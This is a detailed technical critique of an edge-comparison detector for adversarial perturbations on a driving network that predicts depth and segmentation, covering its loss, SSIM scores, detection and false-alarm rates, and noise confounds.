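The loss cannot use the detector's segmentation edges. Training works by asking how the loss would change if the network's weights changed slightly, and a slight change in the weights usually leaves every final class as it was. When a class does flip, the edge jumps at once from 0 to 1. There is no useful gradient in either case. The loss instead uses the class probabilities, which change smoothly. If p_s is the probability of class s and there are S classes, the edge is

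e = (1/S) · Σ |∂p_s|.

The two definitions can differ a lot. In a network with 19 classes, one pixel might be 51% building and 49% car, and its neighbour 49% building and 51% car. Their final classes differ, so the detector registers a full edge of 1, while the edge in the training loss is 0.04/19, or about 0.002. If the probabilities instead change from 99% building and 1% car to 60% and 40%, both pixels are still classified as building and the detector registers no edge, but the training edge is about 0.04, roughly twenty times stronger than in the first case. The loss also uses windows of 3 by 3 pixels instead of 11 by 11. Training therefore improves a score that is only related to the one the detector uses.

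Because the detector uses final classes, an attacker cannot calculate a gradient through it directly, which Klingner and colleagues mention as an advantage. But the smooth version from the training loss is an obvious substitute, and they used it when they attacked their own detector.

They measured the average agreement on the clean KITTI validation images for several versions of the network. The versions that applied the loss to a single pair used a stronger weight, μ = 0.01.

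| Training | Image–segmentation | Image–depth | Segmentation–depth | mIoU | δ < 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge loss | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 50.1% | 89.4% |
| Smoothness penalty instead | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 47.4% | 89.3% |
| Edge loss on image–segmentation only | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 48.8% | 89.4% |
| Edge loss on image–depth only | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 51.1% | 88.5% |
| Edge loss on segmentation–depth only | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 48.5% | 89.1% |
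| Edge loss on all three pairs | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 51.6% | 89.4% |

The full loss raised all three scores, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. Detection improved by more than these small gains might suggest.

Training on the image–depth pair alone had a much larger effect, raising that pair's score from 0.34 to 0.52 and cutting the agreement between segmentation and depth from 0.41 to 0.24. A depth map can match the photograph better by copying the edges of shadows and painted lines, but the segmentation map has no edges there, so the two outputs agree less. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* had already described this fault, which it calls "texture-copy artifacts", and changed its training to reduce it. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that their loss also encourages edges at shadows and textures, where neither output should have any. They accept this because they want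 edges that a perturbation will quickly disturb, even if the outputs are somewhat less accurate.

The smoothness penalty in the table is a standard part of training depth networks. At each pixel it multiplies the depth edge by e^(−g), where g is the image edge, so a depth edge is penalized less where the photograph also has an edge. But the penalty is always lowest where there is no depth edge, and even at a strong image edge of 0.4 it is still two thirds of its full size. This probably explains why it left the image–depth score at 0.34.

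The full loss did little harm to accuracy. Segmentation improved from 50.1% to 51.6% mIoU, and for depth, the share of pixels with δ < 1.25 stayed at 89.4%. The average depth error relative to the true distance rose from 9.9% to 10.1%, while the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, fell from 6.22 to 6.14 metres. Klingner and colleagues chose μ using the same KITTI validation images, so segmentation may improve somewhat less on new images.

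### Why clean images score so low

SSIM is a poor measure of absolute agreement between edge maps, because these maps are close to zero almost everywhere and SSIM is very sensitive to small differences near zero. A segmentation–depth score of 0.44 therefore does not mean that 44% of the edges match. *Understanding SSIM* demonstrates this sensitivity with plain grey images. Two mid-grey images that differ by 2/255 score almost 1, but a black image and one with a brightness of 2/255 score low, although people can hardly tell them apart.

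The formula shows how this affects a street scene. Inside a large area of road, the segmentation map has no edges. If the image or depth edges have an average strength of b in the same patch, the first factor of SSIM becomes

C₁ / (b² + C₁).

The texture of asphalt might change the image by five steps of 1/255 from one pixel to the next, so b is about 0.02 and the factor is only 0.2. The patch then scores 0.2 or less even though the segmentation is correct. This may be the main reason the image–segmentation score stayed at 0.20 or 0.21 however the network was trained.

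Correct depth maps have the same problem. On a flat road, inverse depth increases by the same amount with every row down the image. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the increase is 1/1,500 per row. Dividing this by an average inverse depth of 0.0625, as in the four-pixel example, gives a vertical depth edge of about 0.011 everywhere on the road. The segmentation map has no edge there, and the score for vertical edges is 0.47 even though both predictions are correct.

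These numbers depend strongly on the constants. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the score to floating-point data, gives the usual rule C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible values. It also reports that the inventors of SSIM, who were comparing photographs, called the choice of constants somewhat arbitrary but found that it made little difference. The choice matters more for edge maps, where L has no obvious value because a depth edge has no fixed upper limit. In the asphalt example, doubling L from 1 to 2 raises the factor from 0.2 to 0.5. A score of 0.44 from one implementation therefore cannot be compared with a score from another, and a threshold set for one cannot be reused for the other.

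### What low scores mean for the threshold

Detection depends on how far an attack lowers the score compared with how much the score varies between clean images. A single cut-off chosen because it seems reasonable, such as 0.5, would flag most clean images.

Suppose the image–segmentation scores of clean images follow a bell curve around 0.21. If their standard deviation is 0.03, the threshold that 5% of them fall below is 0.16. If it is 0.08, the threshold is 0.08, and an attack has to cut a typical image's score by more than half before this pair votes for an alarm. A pair with a low average can still be useful if clean images all score about the same, but its score has less room to fall.

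The thresholds also depend on the scenes used to set them. Cobbled streets have stronger image texture than smooth asphalt, so correct predictions could score lower there. A detector with thresholds set on suburban KITTI roads might raise more false alarms in an old town centre. Changing the camera or retraining the network could also shift the scores on clean images, and engineers would have to set the thresholds again.

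Averaging over the whole image hides local errors, as it does with averaged uncertainty. At the network's resolution of 640 by 192 pixels, there are about 123,000 windows. Suppose an attack removes a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall from the segmentation map. At most about 2,100 windows, or 1.7% of the total, touch the missing outline. Even if the score in each of them falls by 0.5, the average falls by less than 0.01, which is unlikely to push a typical image below its threshold.

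## How to read the reported detection rates

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. Klingner and colleagues fixed the false alarm rate at 5% of clean images, since a higher rate would be impractical. When they attacked KITTI images with FGSM at ε = 4, the detector caught 42% of them at a 5% false alarm rate and about 90% at a 20% rate.

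Some papers instead report detection accuracy, the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector classifies correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extends the earlier uncertainty-based detector to more attacks and networks and reports an average accuracy of 89.36%, using whichever threshold gave the highest accuracy. If half the images are attacked, a detector with detection rate D and false alarm rate F has an accuracy of (D + 1 − F)/2. In the KITTI example, that is 69% at 5% false alarms and 85% at 20%, so choosing the more accurate setting would mean accepting four times as many false alarms. An accuracy of 89% is therefore not comparable with a detection rate of 89% at 5% false alarms.

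### Results for three attacks

Klingner and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM and PGD both repeat the FGSM step, but BIM normally starts from the clean image, while PGD starts from a random point nearby. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the detector flagged at a 5% false alarm rate, for attacks computed from the segmentation loss alone.

| Strength | FGSM, KITTI | BIM, KITTI | PGD, KITTI | FGSM, Cityscapes | BIM, Cityscapes | PGD, Cityscapes |
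|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ε = 2 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 43 | 38 | 37 |
| ε = 4 | 42 | 28 | 31 | 100 | 86 | 85 |
| ε = 8 | 97 | 74 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| ε = 16 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ε = 32 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The paper's abstract gives the detection rate as "up to 100%", depending on the strength of the perturbation. That figure is accurate but describes the bottom rows of the table. At ε = 1, the detector flags 6% of attacked KITTI images, hardly more than the 5% of clean images it flags by mistake.

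Detection is consistently better on Cityscapes. This may be because the segmentation decoder was trained on Cityscapes, so its edges may be more regular on clean Cityscapes images. Klingner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Weak attacks that still do damage

Low detection rates at small ε matter because, as Klingner and colleagues acknowledge, PGD at ε = 4 or less can badly mislead the network without being detected. On KITTI, the detector misses 69% of PGD images at ε = 4 and 95% at ε = 2.

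*Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020), from the same group, reports how much of its clean mIoU a very similar network keeps under FGSM attacks on Cityscapes images. The next table sets those figures beside the 2022 detection rates. The match is only approximate, because the 2020 network has the same encoder but no edge loss.

| FGSM on Cityscapes | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
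|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clean mIoU kept (2020 network) | 63.5% | 59.9% | 52.2% | 31.9% | 14.5% |
| Attacked images flagged (2022 detector) | 9% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 1, the network loses more than a third of its segmentation score, and the detector misses 91% of the attacked images. Even ε = 0.25, a quarter of one brightness step, lowered the 2020 network's score by about a quarter. The detector works worst on weak perturbations, and an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would choose the weakest one that does enough harm.

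### Does the detector limit what the network has to withstand?

Klingner and colleagues propose relying on the detector to catch every perturbation above some strength, so that engineers only need to make the network robust to weaker ones, for example through adversarial training. They put this threshold at an ε between 4 and 8 and write that all perturbations are "reliably detected" from ε = 8 upwards.

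The Cityscapes results support a limit of ε = 8, where the detector catches at least 99% of images under all three attacks. The KITTI results don't support that limit, because at ε = 8 the detector catches only 74% of BIM images, 71% of PGD images, and 12% of images with one kind of random noise. A limit of ε = 16 would fit the three attacks on KITTI better, but the detector still misses 4% of PGD images there.

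A limit of this kind also requires detection to stay high at every greater strength. For PGD on KITTI, the rate falls from 96% at ε = 16 to 91% at ε = 32. That is a difference of ten images out of 200, which could be partly chance. But the rate falls similarly, from 98% to 93%, when PGD attacks segmentation and depth together, and it does not fall when PGD attacks depth alone. These tests use the same images, so they do not confirm each other independently, but they suggest that the segmentation map is involved in the drop.

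Maag and Fischer found that strong untargeted iterative attacks often reduce the segmentation map to a few classes in large connected areas with few edges between them, which may explain the fall. A weaker attack that scatters small wrong patches across the road creates many false edges, and these lower the similarity scores. Once the patches merge, the false edges disappear and the score may partly recover, especially where the depth map is also smooth. However, BIM is also an untargeted iterative attack, and its detection rate on KITTI rises slightly at ε = 32, from 98% to 99%, so the cause of the fall remains unknown.

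### Comparison with a confidence score

To judge whether comparing edges is worthwhile, Klingner and colleagues adapted a simpler method from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). This method takes the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen class and treats a low value as a warning. Its inventors, Hendrycks and Gimpel, meant it to find ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, not attacks. The comparison used FGSM on Cityscapes at 5% false alarms:

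| Detector | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 10 | 22 | 50 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 62 |
| Edge comparison | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

About nine tenths of the difference between the averages comes from ε = 2 and ε = 4. Both methods fail at ε = 1, and both work almost perfectly at ε = 16 and above. The averages depend on which perturbation strengths the researchers tested. Leaving out ε = 32, for instance, would lower them to 55% and 70%.

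The edge detector has a large advantage at ε = 4, but the comparison covers only the simplest attack. A confidence score might do worse against PGD, because the large areas of wrong predictions that Maag and Fischer saw after iterative attacks often had low uncertainty. Their detectors also had trouble with those attacks, as did the extended versions that Maag and colleagues tested in 2024.

Those uncertainty-based detectors would be a more demanding comparison for the edge detector because they were built to find attacks, but no such comparison is available. Maag and colleagues name the patch-based consistency check from 2018 as the only existing detector for segmentation and do not mention the edge detector.

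### What 200 images can show

On KITTI, a 5% false alarm rate means the detector flags ten of 200 clean images, so its true false alarm rate on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. The detection rates are uncertain too. The 71% for PGD at ε = 8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 77%. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images, but they come from only three towns.

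Klingner and colleagues also used the KITTI validation images to choose the weight of the edge loss and set the alarm thresholds, which introduces error that these intervals leave out. If false alarms are measured on the same images, the rate will be 5% because the thresholds were set to produce it, and it does not show how often false alarms would occur on new roads. In 2020 the group had used these 200 images only for testing and kept 1,158 others for validation, so a cleaner split was possible.

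The Cityscapes results provide some reassurance. Klingner and colleagues compared their full method with three variants under FGSM, and the ranking was the same on both datasets:

| Version | Average detection, KITTI | Average detection, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59% | 75% |
| No edge loss in training | 53% | 70% |
| Average absolute difference instead of SSIM | 48% | 60% |
| Only the strongest 5% of image and depth edges, all given equal strength | 44% | 54% |

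The edge loss helped most at ε = 8 on KITTI, where it raised detection from 70% to 97%, even though it barely changed the similarity scores on clean images. Replacing the ResNet-18 encoder with an older design, VGG-16, gave an average detection rate of 74% on Cityscapes, so the method does not depend on one encoder. The tables give a single figure for each setting, without a range from repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may come from chance in training.

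### Five percent of what?

If each of the three edge scores is low on 5% of clean images, the two-out-of-three vote flags 0.7% of clean images when errors are independent and 5% when all three scores are always low together. The vote can also do worse than a single score. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) cites a general result that a majority vote can be wrong up to twice as often as its average member. With three voters, the limit is one and a half times, or 7.5% here. The three scores produce 15 low readings per 100 clean images, and each false alarm requires at least two of them, so there can be at most 7.5 false alarms per 100 images. The vote reaches this limit if exactly two scores are low whenever any score is low.

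| How the three scores err | Clean images flagged | False alarms at 20 images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | one every 7 seconds |
| Always all three together | 5% | one per second |
| Always exactly two together | 7.5% | three every 2 seconds |

It therefore matters whether Klingner and colleagues fixed the false positive rate of each score or of the vote. They describe setting a threshold for each score separately, but in their conclusion they report that 5% of clean images are wrongly classified as perturbed, which describes the vote. The results for very weak perturbations also suggest that 5% is the vote's rate, because an image that has hardly changed should be flagged about as often as a clean one. The vote flagged 5% of KITTI images perturbed by PGD at ε = 2, and 4% to 11% of images with the weakest random noise, depending on the noise type and the dataset. If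 it flagged only 0.7% of clean images, these rates would probably be closer to 0.7%. So the vote probably does flag about 5% of clean images, either because they adjusted the thresholds to reach that rate or because the scores tend to be wrong on the same images.

### One false alarm per second

Klingner and colleagues ran the network and detector at 20 images per second. At that speed, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm per second on average, or 3,600 in an hour of driving without any attack, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would be unusable.

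Most alarms would also be false, because attacks are rare. If a share p of all frames is attacked, the share of alarms that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

If a detector catches 97% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, most of its alarms will be false when attacks are rare. For example, if one frame in 10,000 is attacked, or about one every eight minutes at 20 frames per second, the detector raises 97 real alarms and 49,995 false ones in a million frames, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real.

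Catching every attack would hardly change this figure, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

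For FGSM at ε = 16, Klingner and colleagues found a threshold that caught every attacked KITTI image with no false alarms. But no false alarms in 200 images is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, or roughly one every three seconds. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent clean images without a false alarm.

Some researchers now report false alarms per unit of time, which makes it easier to judge how disruptive they would be. The security study *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that its system kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts separate false alarm events per minute, because one misleading situation can set off alarms in several consecutive frames. False alarms in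 5% of frames could mean 3,600 brief alarms in an hour or a single three-minute alarm. The driving study had 50 minutes of validation driving, which it notes is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

### Combining several frames

A car can use several frames to decide whether to react. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian for a full second has to fool the network in about 20 frames, and the detector can count its alarms over that second.

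If errors in different frames were independent, counting alarms over several frames would make detection much more reliable. For example, the detector flags 31% of KITTI images attacked with PGD at ε = 4. Over 20 frames, or one second, it would raise about six alarms during an attack and one without an attack. A rule requiring at least four alarms would catch 91% of one-second attacks and give a false warning in 1.6% of clean seconds. That is about one false warning a minute, which is still too many but far fewer than one a second.

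The number of flagged frames needed to classify a video as attacked has to suit the video's length. *PAT* (2021), a detector for attacks on video classifiers, treats a video as attacked if it flags at least three frames. With a 5% false alarm rate per frame and independent errors, that rule would flag 58% of clean three-second clips at 20 frames per second.

Consecutive frames are nearly the same image. At 50 km/h, a car moves only 70 centimetres between two frames. If the texture of a cobbled street lowers the edge scores in one frame, it will probably lower them in the next. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) gives a way to estimate how much this weakens a vote across frames. A large number of votes with pairwise correlation λ behaves like about 1/λ independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, even hundreds of frames count as only about ten independent ones, and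 with a correlation of 0.7, they count as fewer than two. Frames from different streets would be more independent, but the car has to react before it could collect them.

Other driving monitors differ widely in how much using multiple frames reduces their false alarms. In *LSRE* (2025), which looks for dangerous traffic situations, filtering over time reduced false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames in 30 minutes of simulated normal driving. In *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for 3D object detection, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%, with the threshold set to catch 95% of failures.

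Filtering works well against false alarms that flicker on and off, but does little against those that last as long as the scene that causes them. *LSRE* describes its own false alarms as the flickering kind. Klingner and colleagues report detection rates for single images, which don't show which kind their detector produces. To find out, researchers would need to run it on many hours of ordinary driving and record how long each false alarm lasts.

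## Whether the alarm comes from task disagreement or image noise

Only one of the three scores in Klingner and colleagues' detector compares two predictions. The other two compare a prediction with the camera image, which the attacker has altered directly. The published results suggest that these two scores account for most of the detection, and that image noise causes much of the drop in them.

### No alarm without the image

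Let A mean that the image–segmentation score is below its threshold, B that the image–depth score is, and C that the segmentation–depth score is. The detector requires at least two low scores, so

alarm = (A and B) or (C and (A or B)).

The segmentation–depth score changes the outcome only when exactly one of the two image–output scores is low. If both are low, the detector raises the alarm whether or not segmentation and depth agree. If neither is low, it raises no alarm, however badly the two predictions disagree.

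This matters because the image–output scores can fall even when both predictions are right.

Suppose the camera faces a smooth grey wall, and the network predicts its class and distance correctly. The three edge maps have no edges there, so all three pairs score 1. FGSM then raises or lowers every colour value by ε. If the signs at neighbouring pixels are independent, two neighbours move in opposite directions half the time and differ by 2ε. The other half of the time they move in the same direction and differ by 0, so the average image edge on the wall is ε.

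At ε = 4, this lowers the first factor of SSIM from 1 to about 0.29 for both image–output pairs, using the usual constants. The segmentation–depth score stays at 1 if the predictions do not change. Scores would fall less on textured surfaces, but the detector could raise an alarm even though both predictions are still perfect.

### Random noise sets off the alarm too

Gaussian noise can test this explanation because it isn't computed to mislead a network. It adds to each colour value a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ε. On the grey wall it would produce an average image edge of about 1.13ε, slightly more than FGSM would. If image noise causes the alarm, the detector should flag Gaussian noise about as often as FGSM.

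Klingner and colleagues tested this and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a small share of pixels completely black or white. The table shows the percentage of images flagged at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Perturbation | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, KITTI | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM, KITTI | 6 | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
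| Salt-and-pepper noise, KITTI | 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 99 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise, Cityscapes | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM, Cityscapes | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, Cityscapes | 4 | 4 | 11 | 65 | 100 | 100 |

The detector flags Gaussian noise and FGSM at almost the same rate on both datasets. The largest gap, 49% against 42% on KITTI, is 14 images out of 200. On KITTI the detector even flags Gaussian noise more often than PGD, a stronger attack than FGSM, with rates of 49% against 31% at ε = 4 and 96% against 71% at ε = 8.

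Salt-and-pepper noise fits the same explanation, though it looks like an exception. Because ε is the root mean square of the change, a few large changes can give the same ε as many small ones. Turning a mid-grey pixel black or white changes it by half the pixel range, so at ε = 8 the noise can alter only about 0.4% of pixels. It would add about 1/255 to the average image edge on the grey wall, compared with 8/255 for FGSM. Roughly 60% of the windows that SSIM compares would contain no altered pixel. At ε = 16 that share drops to about 15%, and detection on KITTI rises from 12% to 99%.

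These calculations cover only the image edges. Noise also changes the predictions, and the published rates do not show which of the three scores fell. An alarm triggered by Gaussian noise could still come partly from real disagreement between segmentation and depth.

### One image–output pair is nearly enough

Klingner and colleagues also tested the detector with a single score, to show that it could work for networks that predict only depth or only segmentation. The next table lists the results for these and the other variants at each strength of FGSM attack on Cityscapes. Every version reaches 100% at ε = 16 and ε = 32.

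| Version | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Average of all six strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Image–depth only | 8 | 35 | 97 | 100 | 73 |
| Image–segmentation only | 0 | 4 | 98 | 100 | 67 |
| No edge loss in training | 10 | 27 | 82 | 100 | 70 |
| Average absolute difference instead of SSIM | 5 | 11 | 45 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the strongest 5% of image and depth edges | 6 | 8 | 27 | 86 | 54 |
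| VGG-16 encoder | 23 | 36 | 87 | 100 | 74 |

The image–depth score does not use segmentation, yet it comes within two percentage points of the full detector. Klingner and colleagues present this as a strength because it makes the method suitable for single-task networks. It also means that a high detection rate for the full detector is poor evidence that tasks disagree under attack.

Even the remaining two points may not come from comparing the tasks. At ε = 2, the image–segmentation score alone catches 4% of attacked images and the image–depth score alone catches 35%. Since every alarm requires at least one of these scores to be low, the full detector could catch at most 39% with the same network and thresholds, but it catches 43%. It probably uses looser thresholds for each pair, which could account for the whole gain.

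The 0% for image–segmentation at ε = 1 is odd because it is below the 5% expected for clean images. Either the weak attack slightly raised this score, or the false alarm rate in that test was below 5%. Klingner and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

Two of the other variants also suggest that the alarm comes from image noise. Keeping only the strongest 5% of image edges discards most of the faint edges that a perturbation adds to smooth surfaces, and at ε = 4 it cuts detection from 100% to 27%. Replacing SSIM with the average absolute difference cuts detection to 45%. An extra image edge of 4/255 on the grey wall raises the absolute difference by only 0.016 but removes most of the SSIM score. Klingner and colleagues conclude that gradual differences in edge strength matter for detection, which is consistent with this reading. However, both variants also change how the detector treats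 depth edges, so faint errors in the depth map could explain part of the loss.

The VGG-16 result shows that image noise alone does not explain the alarm. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount whichever encoder the network uses, yet at ε = 1 the detector catches 23% of attacks with VGG-16 and 9% with ResNet-18. At ε = 4, it catches 87% with VGG-16 and 100% with ResNet-18. The difference must come from the predictions, either from how the attack changes them or from how much the scores vary on clean images. The edge loss doesn't help separate the causes, because it trains all three pairs at once.

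### Is an alarm about noise a false alarm?

Random noise also makes predictions worse, so detecting it might be useful in a car. Klingner and colleagues count noise among the perturbations their detector is meant to catch, and point out that a high detection rate matters only where the network performs badly. By that standard, an alarm about noise is useful if the noise has made the predictions much worse.

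Their group had measured the damage in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*. The table combines those figures with the later detection rates, all for Cityscapes. As before, the match is only approximate.

| Perturbation | Share of clean mIoU kept | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ε = 2 | 97.0% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise, ε = 4 | 87.5% | 99% |
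| Gaussian noise, ε = 8 | 61.4% | 100% |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 63.5% | 9% |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 59.9% | 43% |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 52.2% | 100% |

The reply holds at ε = 8 and above, where a planner should distrust the network's predictions whether noise or an attack degraded them. Gaussian noise at ε = 8 lowers the network's segmentation score by more than a third, and at ε = 16 only 28.0% remains.

The reply fails for weaker noise. At ε = 2, Gaussian noise lowers the segmentation score by only 3%, but the detector flags about half the images. At 20 frames per second, that is about ten alarms every second. A camera that becomes slightly noisier at dusk could trigger these alarms without any attacker.

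Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and FGSM at ε = 1 do similar damage, each leaving the network with a little over 60% of its score. The detector flags all of the noisy images but only 9% of the attacked ones. If the alarm mainly followed prediction errors, these rates should be much closer. It seems instead to follow the size of the change to the image, and an effective attack needs only a small change.

The damage figures could weaken this comparison because they cover only segmentation, and the noise may have harmed depth more than the attack did. The figures also use mIoU, which measures area overlap, while the detector compares edges. Noise that made the outline of every object ragged could therefore lower the edge scores a lot and mIoU only slightly.

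### Other detectors and random noise

The same problem occurs in image classification. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) argues that many detectors are likely to mistake random noise for an attack. Its own detector also compares the image with the classifier's output, using a second network trained to redraw images of a given class. If an attack makes the classifier call a cat a dog, the second network redraws the picture as a dog, and the result matches the original poorly. Random noise usually leaves the label correct, so the redrawn picture still matches. Comparing an image with the network's output can therefore be made much less sensitive to harmless noise, at least on the small, simple images used in the paper.

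Another remedy is to add harmless examples to the detector's training data so that it learns which noise is harmless. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that ordinary noise and image compression can cause false alarms in its detector, which looks for noise-like patterns. Training with the added examples greatly reduced these false alarms.

The edge detector has no trained part that could learn to distinguish noise from an attack, so engineers could only lower its three thresholds until noisy images passed. Since it flags Gaussian noise and FGSM at nearly equal rates, thresholds low enough to pass the noisy images would probably pass most FGSM images too.

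*Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, by Bouhlal and Brust, separates the evidence in satellite images from the evidence in the segmentation output. They trained classifiers to tell clean images from altered ones, using a separate classifier and 10,000 altered images for each kind of alteration. One set of classifiers used only statistics of the image, such as its texture and spatial frequencies. Another set used measurements of the segmentation network, and the most informative were simple statistics of its output probabilities.

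| Alteration | AUC from the image | AUC from the network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε about 5 | 1.000 | 0.710 |
| PGD, ε about 25 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation about 13 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation about 25 | 1.000 | 0.654 |

The image statistics perfectly separated clean images from every kind of altered image, including those with blur or inverted colours. They show that an image has changed, whether through an attack or noise. Some of this separation could be an artefact, because the statistics included file size and compression error, which may depend on how the altered images were saved.

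The network measurements were less sensitive but more selective. They made FGSM easier to detect than Gaussian noise five times as strong. This is encouraging for detectors that rely on outputs, but Bouhlal and Brust studied only one task and trained and tested on the same kinds of alteration. Their results do not show whether two tasks would disagree more under attack than under noise.

### The missing experiment

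Researchers would have to test the segmentation–depth comparison alone to find out whether the alarm comes from task disagreement or image noise. Klingner and colleagues report separate results for comparing the image with each output, but not for comparing the two outputs with each other, even though their detector already computes that score for every image. The two outputs have the highest average similarity of any pair on clean images, so their score may have more room to fall. It is unknown whether an attack lowers it more than ordinary noise does.

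The comparison should use noise that lowers both segmentation and depth accuracy about as much as each attack does. For FGSM at ε = 1 on Cityscapes, this would mean Gaussian noise a little below ε = 8. If the consistency check then flagged attacked images more often than noisy ones, the disagreement would be specific to attacks. If it flagged both often and at about the same rate, it would be a general warning about bad predictions, which a car could still use. If it flagged few of either, the alarm in the published tests would have come almost entirely from the image rather than from disagreement between the tasks.

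A second control would use noise that barely changes the network's output. For this control, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects attacks on classifiers through inconsistencies between a network's layers, used only noisy images on which the classifier's answer had not changed. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, its detector flagged 4.77% of the noisy images at ε = 4 and 4.46% at ε = 8, but 17.51% at ε = 32. For a driving network, researchers could keep the noisy images on which the depth and segmentation maps both stay nearly the same. Any rise in alarms on those images would have to come mainly from the image edges.

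Researchers could also run the edge comparison with image edges from the clean photograph and predictions from the attacked one, then do the reverse. The first version isolates the damage to the predictions, and the second isolates the noise in the image. This would show directly how much each contributes to the alarm, but it would only work in a laboratory, because a car would not have the clean photograph.

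A detector that compares the tasks' outputs without using the image cannot respond directly to image noise. Chen and colleagues compare object boxes and masks this way, but they tested their detector on attacks, not on random noise. They suggest trying depth estimation with semantic segmentation next.

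## Why one perturbation might not fool every task

No published test isolates the comparison between depth and segmentation, so the case for it rests mainly on a theoretical argument:

1. Depth and segmentation have different losses, so the image changes that raise one loss fastest are not the ones that raise the other fastest.
2. An attacker with a limited perturbation strength cannot make both sets of changes in full.
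3. At least one task therefore suffers less damage than it would under an attack of its own, or damage of a different kind.
4. The two outputs therefore disagree, and a detector can notice.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) turned the first three steps into a theorem in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. Klingner and colleagues cite it to support the idea that several tasks are hard to attack at once. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still called the benefits of multi-task learning for robustness "quite well-explored". But the theorem implies little protection for two tasks, and it doesn't cover the final step, from damage to disagreement.

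### Adding up two gradients

A task's gradient contains one number for each colour value in the image. Together these numbers form an arrow pointing towards the image change that raises the task's loss fastest. If an attacker may move the image a small distance d, the loss can rise by about d times the arrow's length. Mao and colleagues therefore use the gradient's average length to measure vulnerability.

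In their analysis, a joint attack on M tasks tries to raise the average of the M losses. The gradient of this average is the average of the tasks' gradients:

R = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

Its squared length is

|R|² = ( Σ |gᵢ|² + 2 Σ_{i<j} gᵢ·gⱼ ) / M².

The product gᵢ·gⱼ is positive if two gradients point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they oppose each other. Suppose every gradient has the same average squared length σ², and the average product for any two tasks is ρσ², where ρ is their correlation. There are M squared lengths and M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the average of |R|² is

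σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M.

The theorem itself allows a different correlation for each pair. For two tasks, the length of the joint gradient relative to that of a single task is

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

| Correlation ρ | Angle between the gradients | Relative length | Extra strength needed for full effect on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.71 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | 15% |
| 1 | 0° | 1 | none |

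If the two gradients are equally long, the strongest joint perturbation points halfway between them. It raises each loss by 71%, 87% or 100% of what an attack on that task alone would achieve when the gradients are 90°, 60° or 0° apart, respectively. Even when the gradients are perpendicular, an attacker can get the full effect on both depth and segmentation by increasing the perturbation's strength from 4 to 5.7.

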